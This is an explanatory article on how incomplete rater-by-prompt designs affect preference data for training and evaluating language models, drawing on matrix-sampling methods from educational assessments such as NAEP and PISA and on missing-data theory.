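# Designing preference collection when each rater judges only a few prompts

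## What is a rater-by-prompt design, and why is it nearly always incomplete?

Preference collection means gathering human judgments about the responses of AI systems, mainly large language models. Developers use these judgments to train models, and evaluators use them to rank models. Usually, a rater (also called an annotator, labeller or user in papers) reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. In a common variant, the rater scores each response on a scale. One rater's answer about one prompt is called a judgment.

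A rater-by-prompt design specifies which raters judge which prompts. It can be shown as a table, called the rater-by-prompt matrix, with a row for each rater and a column for each prompt. Each cell holds that rater's judgment of that prompt, or is empty if none was collected. In most preference datasets, more than 98% of the cells are empty. The allocation scheme is the rule that decides which cells to fill.

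### How judgments train a reward model

In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training sequence. A language model first learns from large amounts of text and from example answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of its responses. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number.

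The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points 95%. Given n judgments, the developers look for the scoring function r that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the average log-likelihood

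(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ) ),

where xᵢ is the prompt in judgment i.

This sum depends only on differences in score, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change it. Bradley–Terry scores therefore support comparisons only between responses to the same prompt, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*. Reward models that learn from raters' scores, such as those trained on HelpSteer2, do not have this limit.

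The sum also has no term for the rater, so two judgments from one person count the same as two from different people. Suppose three of four judgments on a pair favour A. Taken alone, that pair gives a best-fitting gap of ln 3, about 1.1, whether four raters each have a three-in-four chance of choosing A or three firmly prefer A and the fourth firmly prefers B. Telling these cases apart takes an extra term for the rater and a dataset that records who judged what. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such data in *PRISM-X*, so they could fine-tune one language model on pooled judgments and another with a learned vector for each rater.

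### Four ways to fill the matrix

The toy example below has six raters and six prompts. A number marks a prompt that the rater judged, and a dot marks an empty cell.

| Rater | Crossed design | Batch design | Random sparse allocation | One judgment per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1 2 3 · · · | 1 · 3 · · 6 | 1 · · · · · |
| R2 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1 2 3 · · · | · 2 3 · 5 · | · 2 · · · · |
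| R3 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1 2 3 · · · | 1 · · 4 5 · | · · 3 · · · |
| R4 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | · · · 4 5 6 | · 2 · 4 · 6 | · · · 4 · · |
| R5 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | · · · 4 5 6 | · · 3 4 · 6 | · · · · 5 · |
| R6 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | · · · 4 5 6 | 1 2 3 · · · | · · · · · 6 |

The crossed design takes 36 judgments. The batch design and the random sparse allocation each take 18, three per rater, but they differ in which prompts have raters in common. Six prompts make 15 pairs, and in the batch design nine of those pairs share no rater. If prompts 4 to 6 receive higher scores, the data cannot show whether the responses are better or the raters are more generous. In the random allocation, every pair except prompts 5 and 6 shares at least one rater. However, prompt 3 happens to receive four judgments and prompt 5 only two. The balanced incomplete block designs used in educational testing avoid this unevenness by fixing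 the counts beforehand. If each rater makes only one judgment, no two prompts share a rater.

Fully crossed data are rare. The best-known example, *DICES Dataset*, concerns safety rather than general preference. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States assess the same 350 chatbot conversations, then dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 complete rows. Their larger companion set, DICES-990, is incomplete because each of its 173 raters saw only some of the 990 conversations.

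The batch pattern is common in crowdsourcing. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) divided 107,620 social media comments into batches of 20 and had the same five people rate every comment in a batch. Their totals imply about 31 ratings per rater, so some people must have rated more than one batch, and only those people link the batches.

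Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. A third of the rater-by-prompt cells are therefore full, and each prompt has about 5,000 judgments. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, filled a much smaller share of the cells, giving each of 4,309 raters 40 of 4,554 comments, but made sure that at least three raters from each of eight world regions judged every comment.

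Chatbot Arena, later LM Arena, is at the sparse end of these designs. Visitors to the public website type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. By January 2024 it held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or 2.7 per user, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*. Since visitors write their own prompts, each conversation has a single judge. The site has since grown to more than three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but its data are still sparse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the public log up to August 2024, which has 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or 3.7 each. The typical voter cast fewer than that. Among the votes on models with fixed versions, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%, and the other 99% averaged about 2.5 votes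 each.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, also let raters write their own prompts, but recruited 1,500 people and kept each for over an hour, so each rater's row contains more judgments.

Most datasets for training reward models are built by sending each prompt to a few people from a vendor's pool. HelpSteer2 used at least three raters per response. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has four judgments on every response pair, two from raters with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five judgments per item as standard evaluation practice, usually without persistent rater identifiers.

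### The shapes of real datasets

The table compares these collections. Any mean per rater it gives is approximate and comes from dividing the published totals.

| Dataset and source | Raters | Prompts or items | Judgments per rater | Judgments per prompt | Who chose the prompts | Rater identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, January 2024, Chiang and colleagues | 90,051 | 243,329 conversations | 2.7 (mean) | 1 | Raters | Hashed network address in the later public log |
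| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | 27,172 messages in 8,011 conversations | 19 (median) | 1 | Raters | Yes, pseudonymous |
| PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues | 530 | About 2,100 opening prompts | 4 opening prompts | 1 | Raters | Yes, linked to PRISM |
| DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues | 123 | 350 conversations | 350 | 123 | Researchers | Yes |
| Stanford toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 | 107,620 comments | 31 (mean) | 5 | Researchers | Yes |
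| D3code, Davani and colleagues | 4,309 | 4,554 comments | 40 | At least 24 | Researchers | Yes |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 | 10,681 | 36 (mean) | 3.4 (mean) | Researchers, mostly from shared ChatGPT conversations | First release merged the judgments |
| MultiPref, *ResponseRank* | 227 | 5,323, with 10,461 response pairs | 184 pairs (mean) | 4 per pair | Researchers, mostly from real user requests | First release merged the judgments |
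| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | 2,582 widely shared, plus others | 67 (median) | At least 10 on the shared prompts | Both | Yes |

DICES-350 fills its whole matrix. MultiPref fills just under 2% of the cells, D3code about 1%, HelpSteer2 about a third of 1%, the Stanford data 0.03% and the Arena about one cell in 90,000. PRISM-X, the newest collection in the table, brought back 530 of the PRISM raters after two years and collected 67,821 separate choices, ranks and scores. Each rater gave many judgments, but each prompt still has only one rater, because the raters again wrote their own prompts. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data of 2022 have very few raters and very long rows. Zhang and colleagues count 115 people who made 169,352 comparisons, one per prompt, and the release does not show who made which.

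### Why the cells stay empty

Cost is much of the reason these designs are incomplete. Kumar and colleagues paid one dollar for a session of 20 comments, and the median session took 13 minutes. Collecting five ratings per comment cost roughly $27,000 in payments. A crossed design with the same raters and comments would have needed 1.86 billion ratings and cost about $93 million, and each rater would have worked for more than 1,100 hours. Anyone with a realistic budget has to choose between many raters and many prompts, and people who train reward models usually want tens of thousands of prompts.

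Some cells could not hold a useful judgment even with unlimited funding, because a rater who can't read Korean, for example, can't give an informed opinion on a Korean answer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 raters, and required software experience for coding tasks, a relevant degree for scientific tasks, and fluency for tasks in 13 languages besides English. When raters write their own prompts, cells are empty because the interface never shows one rater's prompt to another.

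Filling the matrix slowly is only a partial remedy, because raters change. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on fixed pairs of models and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Choices between the two answers were much steadier, and the stronger model's share of them showed no trend in 2024. Absolute scores collected over a year may therefore mix several standards in one column, so comparisons are safer.

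### Three kinds of missing data

The harm from empty cells depends less on their number than on why they are empty. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Let F be the pattern of filled cells, Y all the judgments raters would give if asked (observed or not), and X the recorded facts about raters and prompts.

Data are missing completely at random when the pattern F is independent of Y and X: P(F | Y, X) = P(F). The 15,000-person survey is an example because it assigned each person 20 prompts at random. The judgments on each prompt are then a random sample of what all the participants would have said, so the gaps reduce precision without adding bias. Planned missingness applies the same idea by having the collector leave cells empty according to a random rule fixed in advance.

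Under a weaker condition, confusingly called missing at random, the pattern depends only on recorded data: P(F | Y, X) = P(F | Y_seen, X). In HelpSteer2, for example, three raters scored each response, and the vendor added two more if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. A plain average over all judgments would therefore overweight contentious responses. An analyst who has the first three scores can see why the extra ones were added and correct for this, for instance by averaging within each response first.

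In the remaining case, missing not at random, which judgments are missing depends on their unseen values, even after accounting for all the recorded data. HelpSteer2 also provides an example of this, at a later step. Wang and colleagues kept only the three scores that agreed best, then removed the responses on which even those differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Together with the vendor's own checks, this filtering removed about half of all judgments. The released file is therefore missing some judgments because of the scores the raters gave.

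Deleting dissenting judgments has a large effect on apparent agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which adds direct comparisons to the same data, reports a weighted Cohen's kappa (an agreement statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.489 for the raw comparisons and 0.878 after similar deletions. Some of the deleted judgments were surely careless, but a filter that removes disagreement will raise agreement even if the dissenters were sincere. The higher kappa therefore doesn't by itself show an improvement in quality, which is how the paper presents it.

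Often nobody can tell whether judgments are missing at random. D3code raters could answer "I do not understand this message", and Davani and colleagues removed those answers before further analysis. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave that answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China. The data are missing at random if region and other recorded traits fully explain the gaps, but not if people within a region tend to be puzzled by comments they would otherwise have found harmless. We cannot tell which is true from the filled cells, because checking would require the missing judgments. Letting raters choose their own prompts is itself a source of bias, and it raises the same problem on a larger scale.

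### What a collection can aim to estimate

The term "human preference" covers at least six different targets, though reports on preference data often treat it as one quantity. In the table, y is the judgment a given person would make on a given prompt, and u is how much that person values a given response.

| Target | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean judgment on one prompt | Average of y over the population, for that prompt |
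| Mean over all prompts | Average of y over the population and over the prompts of interest |
| Average utility | Average of u over the population, for one response |
| Majority's choice | The response that more than half of the population prefers |
| Subgroup means | Average of y within each group, such as an age band or a country |
| Spread of opinion | The variance of y across people, or its whole distribution |

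The response most people choose can differ from the one with the higher average utility. If six of ten people value A one point above B, and the other four value B three points above A, the majority chooses A, but B is worth 0.6 points more on average, since (6 × 1 − 4 × 3) / 10 = −0.6. A choice between two responses doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one. Scores give some information about this, which is partly why PRISM used a sliding scale, although Kirk and colleagues grant that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

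When each prompt has only a few ratings, many prompts may have none from a given subgroup. In the Stanford data, LGBTQ+ raters made up 16% of the pool, and their odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other raters, with other traits held constant. If five raters were drawn at random for each comment, about 42% of comments would have no LGBTQ+ rater. It would still be possible to estimate the group's average rating over all comments, but not its average for each comment.

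The best design therefore depends on what the study is meant to estimate. A few judgments on each of many prompts may be enough to estimate the mean over all prompts. Estimating the spread of opinion on a particular prompt requires many raters on that prompt, and separating a rater's habits from the merits of the responses requires several judgments from that rater.

Spread matters because raters often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those left out of the HelpSteer2 release. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The two rates are not directly comparable, because MultiPref raters compared the responses directly and HelpSteer2 raters scored each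 one separately. Both rates also come from responses by models that are now old, though the reasons for disagreement may well have changed less than the rates. When the researchers sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause, they found differences over how long an answer should be in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these data favoured one response about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed. This held whether the models were trained on the majority's label for each pair or on every judgment as a separate example.

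## How do large assessments measure a population when each person answers only a few questions?

Educational assessments have worked with incomplete matrices since the 1960s. An agency that wants to know how well a country's 13-year-olds do mathematics needs hundreds of questions to cover the subject, but schools can spare each student for only an hour or two. With matrix sampling, each student answers a sample of the questions, and the whole group covers all of them. Students correspond to raters, and test questions (called items) correspond to prompts. Braun and Kirsch (2025) explain in *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts* that these assessments always report results for groups, so they can work with very rough information about each person.

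### From item sampling to booklets

The idea owes much to Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation. Lord (1961), in *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling*, considered how to find the distribution of scores on a 70-item test in a population of 1,000 people. One could give the whole test to 100 of them, or give each of the 1,000 a different sample of seven items. Both yield 7,000 answers. On real data, the seven-item samples gave a slightly better estimate of the distribution than the full test usually did.

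Asking many people a few questions each works well because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A hundred people are a small sample of a population, however many questions each answers. According to the American Institutes for Research, a US research organisation, Lord showed in 1962 that the proportion of correct answers has a smaller standard error when many people take one item each than when fewer people take many. *Estimating Moments by Item-Sampling* (Lord, 1963) gave formulas for the mean and variance of the scores people would have had on the full test. Assessments still ask each student more than one question, because finding another student costs much more than asking the same student another question.

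The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which began testing in 1969, used a simple form of matrix sampling. It divided its items into separate booklets of about 45 minutes, and everyone in a testing session took the same one. Kolen writes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that a tape recording read the questions aloud, which set the pace and helped weak readers. This is a batch design, so the data cannot show how items in different booklets are related. Each booklet also went to relatively few schools, so an unusual school had a large effect on the booklet's results.

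ETS proposed a new design, balanced incomplete block spiralling, in 1983 and first used it in the 1983–84 assessment. Balanced incomplete blocks are used to compose the booklets so that items overlap evenly. Spiralling is how the booklets are handed out. Staff stack them in rotating order, so that students sitting together get different booklets and each block reaches a few students in many schools. ETS had to drop the tape recordings because the students in a room were no longer answering the same questions.

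### Seven blocks in seven booklets

Frey, Hartig and Rupp (2009), in *Booklet Designs in Large-scale Assessments*, treat booklet design as a problem of allocating items under constraints. The main constraint is usually testing time. Designers first group the items into blocks, each a fixed set in a fixed order, and then assign the blocks to booklets.

In a balanced incomplete block design, every block appears in the same number of booklets, and every pair of blocks appears together in the same number of booklets. Let v be the number of blocks, b the number of booklets, k the blocks in each booklet, r the booklets that contain a given block, and λ the booklets that contain a given pair. Two equations must hold:

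b × k = v × r

r × (k − 1) = λ × (v − 1)

The upper equation counts the block positions across all booklets in two ways, and the lower one does the same for the number of times a given block shares a booklet with another block. With seven blocks, three to a booklet, and each pair appearing together once, the lower equation becomes 2r = 6, so each block must appear in three booklets. The upper equation then gives b = 7 × 3 / 3 = 7 booklets.

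The equations don't guarantee that such a design exists, but for seven blocks it is easy to construct:

1. Write the letters A to G in a circle.
2. Put A, B and D in the first booklet.
3. Move every letter one step round the circle to get the next booklet, which is B, C and E.
4. Repeat until there are seven booklets. The last contains G, A and C.

This works because A and B are one step apart, B and D are two, and A and D are three. Any two letters in a circle of seven are one, two or three steps apart by the shorter route, so each of the 21 pairs appears exactly once as the pattern moves round the circle.

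In the table, the number shows a block's position in the booklet, and a dot marks a block that the booklet leaves out.

| Booklet | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | · | 3 | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | 1 | 2 | · | 3 | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | 1 | 2 | · | 3 | · |
| 4 | · | · | · | 1 | 2 | · | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | · | · | · | 1 | 2 | · |
| 6 | · | 3 | · | · | · | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | · | 3 | · | · | · | 1 |

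Each block appears once in each of the three positions, so any fatigue affects all blocks equally. Three-sevenths of the students answer any given block, and one-seventh answer any given pair of blocks. Gonzalez and Rutkowski point out a practical drawback in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, which is that three blocks do not divide evenly into two sessions separated by a break.

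Larger pools need many more booklets. With 13 blocks and three per booklet, it takes 26 booklets for every pair of blocks to appear together once. *Sample Block Design* shows this layout.

### What pairing blocks makes possible

An analyst can calculate the covariance between two blocks directly only if some students answered both. These covariances determine how widely students differ on the subject as a whole. If S₁ to S₇ are a student's scores on the seven blocks and T is their sum, then

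Var(T) = Σ Var(Sⱼ) + 2 Σ Cov(Sⱼ, Sₖ),

where the second sum runs over all 21 pairs. The mean of T needs no pairs at all, since it is just the sum of the seven block means. Its variance needs every pair.

Gonzalez and Rutkowski give an example in which one booklet contains blocks A and B and another contains B and C, so nobody answers both A and C. Suppose each block has a variance of 1 and the two observed correlations are both 0.6. The correlation between A and C could then be anything from −0.28 to 1, and the variance of the total anything from 4.84 to 7.4. More students would not narrow these ranges. A third booklet containing C and A would determine the correlation, as would an assumption about how the blocks are related.

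Partially balanced designs deliberately leave out some pairs of blocks. *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design*, from NAEP's parent agency, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), describes a design with eight blocks and 16 booklets of two blocks each. Blocks A to D cover one content area and E to H another. Twelve booklets cover every pair within each area, and the other four pair A with F, B with E, C with G, and D with H. Each block still appears twice in each position.

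Covering all 28 pairs would have taken 28 booklets. Each block would then have appeared seven times, so it could not have appeared equally often in both positions. With 16,000 students, the smaller design assigns 1,000 to each pair it includes, while the full design would have assigned about 570. But the smaller design collects no data on 12 of the 16 pairs that cross the two areas. The relation between the areas must be estimated from the other four, which is reasonable if the blocks within an area are more or less interchangeable.

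### How NAEP, PISA and TIMSS do it now

In 1988 NAEP stopped mixing subjects within a booklet, so each student now answers questions on only one subject. This "focused" design needs far fewer booklets, but it makes correlations between subjects impossible to estimate, according to the American Institutes for Research. Most NAEP assessments have been digital since 2017. These assessments still use balanced or partially balanced blocks and take each student about an hour and a half, according to NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design*.

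TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, tests students in grades 4 and 8. Its 2007 mathematics test for grade 8 had 215 items in 14 blocks, and each student received a booklet with two of those blocks. Each block appeared in two booklets, so shared blocks linked the booklets without every block being paired with every other.

PISA, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds, covers reading, mathematics and science. In 2018 each student took two of the three. That year PISA also introduced adaptive testing for reading, which gives students harder or easier questions depending on their early answers. *A framework for comparing large-scale survey assessments* (van Rijn, Por and colleagues, 2024) reported that PISA would extend this to all three subjects in 2025. In an adaptive test, the questions a student isn't given are related to the student's ability, but the analysis can allow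 for this to avoid bias.

### The three-form design for surveys

Survey researchers use a similar method to shorten questionnaires. In the three-form design, they divide the questions into a common part X and three further parts, A, B and C. Everyone answers X and two of the other parts:

| Form | X | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

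If each part has 30 questions, the survey covers 120 while each person answers 90. With 3,000 respondents, each question in X gets 3,000 answers and each question in the other parts gets 2,000. Any question in A and any question in B are both answered by 1,000 of the same people, so there is some data for estimating every covariance. Without X, this is a balanced incomplete block design with three blocks and three booklets of two blocks each. Researchers usually put the questions that matter most in X. In preference collection, the counterpart of X is a set of anchor prompts that many or all raters judge.

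The three-form design is one kind of split questionnaire, a survey that gives different people different parts of a long list of questions. For instance, if a survey has a common part and six others, each person could answer the common part and two of the six, which makes 15 forms, one for each pair. Each form is shorter than the full questionnaire, but fewer people answer any given pair of questions. Shorter forms can also bring in people who would otherwise not reply. Gonzalez and Rutkowski cite a 1988 mail survey of school principals in which the item-sampled version got significantly higher response rates than the full one.

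### Why random gaps can be ignored

An analyst working with any of these designs can fit a model to the answers collected and leave the allocation scheme out of the calculation. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the conditions for this in 1976. Let θ stand for what the analyst wants to estimate, such as the mean and spread of ability. As before, F is the pattern of filled cells and Y_seen the answers collected, while Y_miss stands for those never collected. The probability of the observed data, including the pattern, is

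P(Y_seen, F | θ) = ∫ P(Y_seen, Y_miss | θ) × P(F | Y_seen, Y_miss) dY_miss.

If staff assign the booklets at random, the probability of the pattern does not depend on anyone's answers. It is a constant c, which equals (1/7)ⁿ when each of n students has an equal and independent chance of getting any of seven booklets. The constant comes outside the integral, leaving

P(Y_seen, F | θ) = c × P(Y_seen | θ).

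Whatever value of θ makes the right-hand factor largest also makes the whole expression largest, so c has no effect on the estimate.

The same step works when the pattern depends only on answers the analyst can see, because P(F | Y_seen) contains nothing to integrate over. This is why adaptive tests are manageable, but the analysis has to include the early answers that determined which questions came next. If an analyst keeps only the later answers, the harder questions will appear to have been answered by an ordinary sample of students, when only strong students saw them. A simple average of the later answers has the same problem.

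The argument applies only to gaps that the designers planned. Students also leave gaps when they skip hard questions or run out of time, and those gaps were not assigned at random.

### How sparse can the matrix become?

Gonzalez and Rutkowski tested the effect of sparseness by simulation. They created 4,000 artificial students and a pool of 56 items, and generated answers from the two-parameter logistic model:

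P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is one student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares a student with an item rather than one response with another. Half the students belonged to a high-status group and half to a low-status group, and the groups' average abilities differed by about 1.4 standard deviations.

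Students answered all 56 items in one condition and 24 in another, which used the seven-booklet design above. In the two sparsest conditions they answered 16 or 8, and each block was paired only with its two neighbours in a ring. The results below are averages over 100 runs.

| Items per student | Answers per item | Correlation of estimated with true ability | Estimated gap between groups (true gap 1.39) | Correlation of estimated with true difficulty | Correlation of estimated with true discrimination |
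|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4,000 | 0.974 | 1.36 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| 24 | About 1,700 | 0.946 | 1.30 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| 16 | About 1,150 | 0.925 | 1.24 | 0.994 | 0.966 |
| 8 | About 570 | 0.869 | 1.10 | 0.983 | 0.936 |

The overall mean stayed within 0.03 of its true value throughout. Estimates of item difficulty were also accurate, even when six-sevenths of the matrix was empty. Because the number of students was fixed, a sparser matrix always meant fewer answers per item, so the simulation's results cannot separate the two effects.

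Estimates for individual students lost more accuracy, which made the comparison between groups less accurate too. With eight items per student, the estimated gap between high- and low-status students was only 79% of the true gap. The standard deviation of estimated ability also fell, from 0.984 with all 56 items to 0.872 with eight, against a true value of 0.994. When a student has given few answers, the estimation method pulls that student's score towards the average for all students, so high-status students' scores move down and low-status students' scores move up. Sampling more students would not fix this. NAEP and its successors avoid it by estimating group distributions with a model that includes background information, and by publishing plausible values (random draws from the range of abilities consistent with a student's data) instead of single best guesses.

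These results are close to a best case. The artificial students followed the model exactly, never tired and never skipped a question, and the difficulty of the items suited them. The sparsest design also depended on the model's assumption that one ability governs every answer. Only 14 of its 91 pairs of blocks ever appeared together, but with a single ability, the remaining pairs could still be compared through a chain of other blocks.

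### Position, context and the 1986 reading scores

All these designs assume that an item is equally hard wherever it appears. In practice, students find late questions harder, because they are tired or short of time. The items that come before a question can also affect how hard it is. *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* (Mazzeo and von Davier, 2008) found evidence of such effects in each of PISA's first three assessments. PISA hands out booklets at random, so average scores should have been nearly the same for each booklet, but in virtually every country they differed by far more than chance allows.

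Balancing positions helps, but less when a booklet mixes subjects. If a reading block is harder in second place than in first, the errors partly cancel for a student who takes two reading blocks, one in each place, but a student who takes one reading block and one mathematics block gets a reading score that is too high or too low. PISA corrected for this with the same adjustments for all countries, although the size of the effects varied between them. Drawing on their own experience with NAEP, Mazzeo and von Davier recommended single-subject booklets and said that NAEP had seen no such effects since adopting them.

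NAEP had learned to be cautious from its 1986 reading results. Average scores fell steeply from 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. Rothman (1988) wrote in the *Education Week* article *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that nothing similar had happened in NAEP's 18-year history. A fall that large in two years was hard to believe, and NAEP delayed publishing the results.

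The 1986 test had reused passages and questions from 1984, but the booklets had changed in several ways:

- The old questions appeared in new blocks, at different positions and beside different neighbours.
- Reading shared a booklet with mathematics, science or other subjects, where in 1984 it had shared one with writing.
- Each block had more questions and one or two more minutes.
- The ink colour and the length of the printed lines were different, and students filled in an oval where they had previously circled an answer.

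ETS began by searching the existing data. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the assessment as a cause, or estimate the effect of those changes, because no group of students had taken the old version in 1986.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a federal panel blamed the changes anyway. The panel noted that the 1986 test was given 22 days earlier in the year and included more background questions. It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One of its 15 members, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She thought the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have harmed weaker readers, but the available data were not enough to settle the disagreement.

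NAEP got better evidence from an experiment in 1988. It drew two random samples at each age and tested one with the 1984 booklets and procedures and the other with those of 1986. Since both groups came from the same population in the same year, any real change in reading ability would affect them equally. Their results differed by 2 to 8 points on the NAEP scale, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. The differences at age 17 (0.22) and age 13 (0.16) were both larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

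The experiment measured the combined effect of the changes, so nobody knows how much was due to question order and how much to, say, the answer ovals. It also didn't fully explain the drop in scores, because the effect was smallest at age 9, one of the two ages at which scores had dropped. The final report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), still found a slight decline at all ages in 1986 and a recovery by 1988. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), NAEP considered these figures too poorly understood to publish the 1986 results. The final report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

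NAEP split into two programmes after 1986. The long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures from one round to the next, while the main assessment could follow changes in teaching. NAEP also began to link years only through blocks repeated intact. When it changes a design, it runs a "bridge study" like the 1988 experiment, giving the old and new versions to equivalent random samples and adjusting the trend for the difference.

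### How far the analogy extends to preference data

Much of this applies to preference collection. If a collector assigns prompts by a random rule, the argument for ignoring the gaps still applies unchanged. Raters can tire as students do, so it makes sense to vary the order of their prompts. Bridge studies would be useful too. If a company rewrites its rating instructions and the judgments shift, it cannot tell whether the raters, the responses or the instructions caused the shift. Keeping a random tenth of raters on the old instructions for a while would help it find out with little extra effort.

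The number of prompts is a serious obstacle. HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts, which make about 57 million pairs of prompts. A rater who judges 36 prompts covers 630 pairs, so it would take at least 90,000 raters to cover every pair once, and HelpSteer2 had about 1,000. Each prompt also received only three or four judgments, while the sparsest condition in the simulation had about 570 answers per item. Few preference datasets resemble an educational assessment in these ways. The 15,000-person survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues is an exception, because it used only 60 prompts and gave each person 20. About 1,600 people judged both prompts in any given pair, but 60 prompts are far too few to train a general reward model.

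Unlike preference judgments, test items also have right answers, so test makers can assume that a more able student is more likely to succeed on every item. They can treat an item that breaks this pattern as faulty. But when raters split over whether a long answer is better than a short one, the split may be a real difference in taste, and removing the prompt would then discard what the study was meant to measure.

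Tests also differ from preferences in that a single trait accounts for much of how students perform within a school subject. Even for tests this is only approximately true, and Mazzeo and von Davier accept that a single score captures, at best, average performance across several facets of a subject. A single trait probably describes preferences much less well. Someone may want brief answers to coding questions and long ones to medical questions, and be strict about rudeness but relaxed about small errors. One number per rater cannot represent this, so a chain of overlapping blocks cannot replace asking the same people about both kinds of prompt.

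One compromise is to balance topics instead of individual prompts. A collector could sort prompts into seven topics and use the seven-booklet design above, giving each rater a random selection of prompts from three topics. One-seventh of the raters would then judge prompts from any given pair of topics, however many prompts there were. The collector would learn how preferences in one topic relate to preferences in another, but would still learn little about opinion on any particular prompt.

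## What bias arises when raters and prompts are not matched at random?

An analyst can ignore the missing judgments if prompts are assigned to raters at random, but much preference collection doesn't work that way. Visitors to LM Arena ask about whatever they are working on, and vendors send coding prompts to programmers. Different kinds of prompts are then judged by different kinds of people, and a reward model trained on the pooled judgments can attribute differences between raters to the prompts.

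### A preference that nobody holds

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. People in the first group choose a concise response over a detailed one with probability 0.8, and people in the second do so with probability 0.3. The prompt makes no difference to either group, so the population figure is 0.55 for every prompt. Now let the first group supply 90% of the judgments on coding prompts and the second group 90% of those on essay prompts. The pooled shares choosing the concise response are

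Coding: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

Essays: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgments puts the concise response 1.10 points ahead on coding prompts and 0.62 points behind on essay prompts. The correct figure is 0.20 points ahead on both. A language model trained against these scores would learn to be brief about code and expansive in essays, although nobody in the population wants it to switch. Collecting more judgments from the same sources would only make the wrong figures more precise. The overall average doesn't reveal the error, because with equal numbers of coding and essay judgments the concise response wins at a rate of 0.55, which is the correct rate.

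With two groups, the error for a prompt type is the first group's excess share of the judgments multiplied by the difference between the groups. For coding, this is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.20. The error is zero if the groups agree or if each supplies judgments in proportion to its size.

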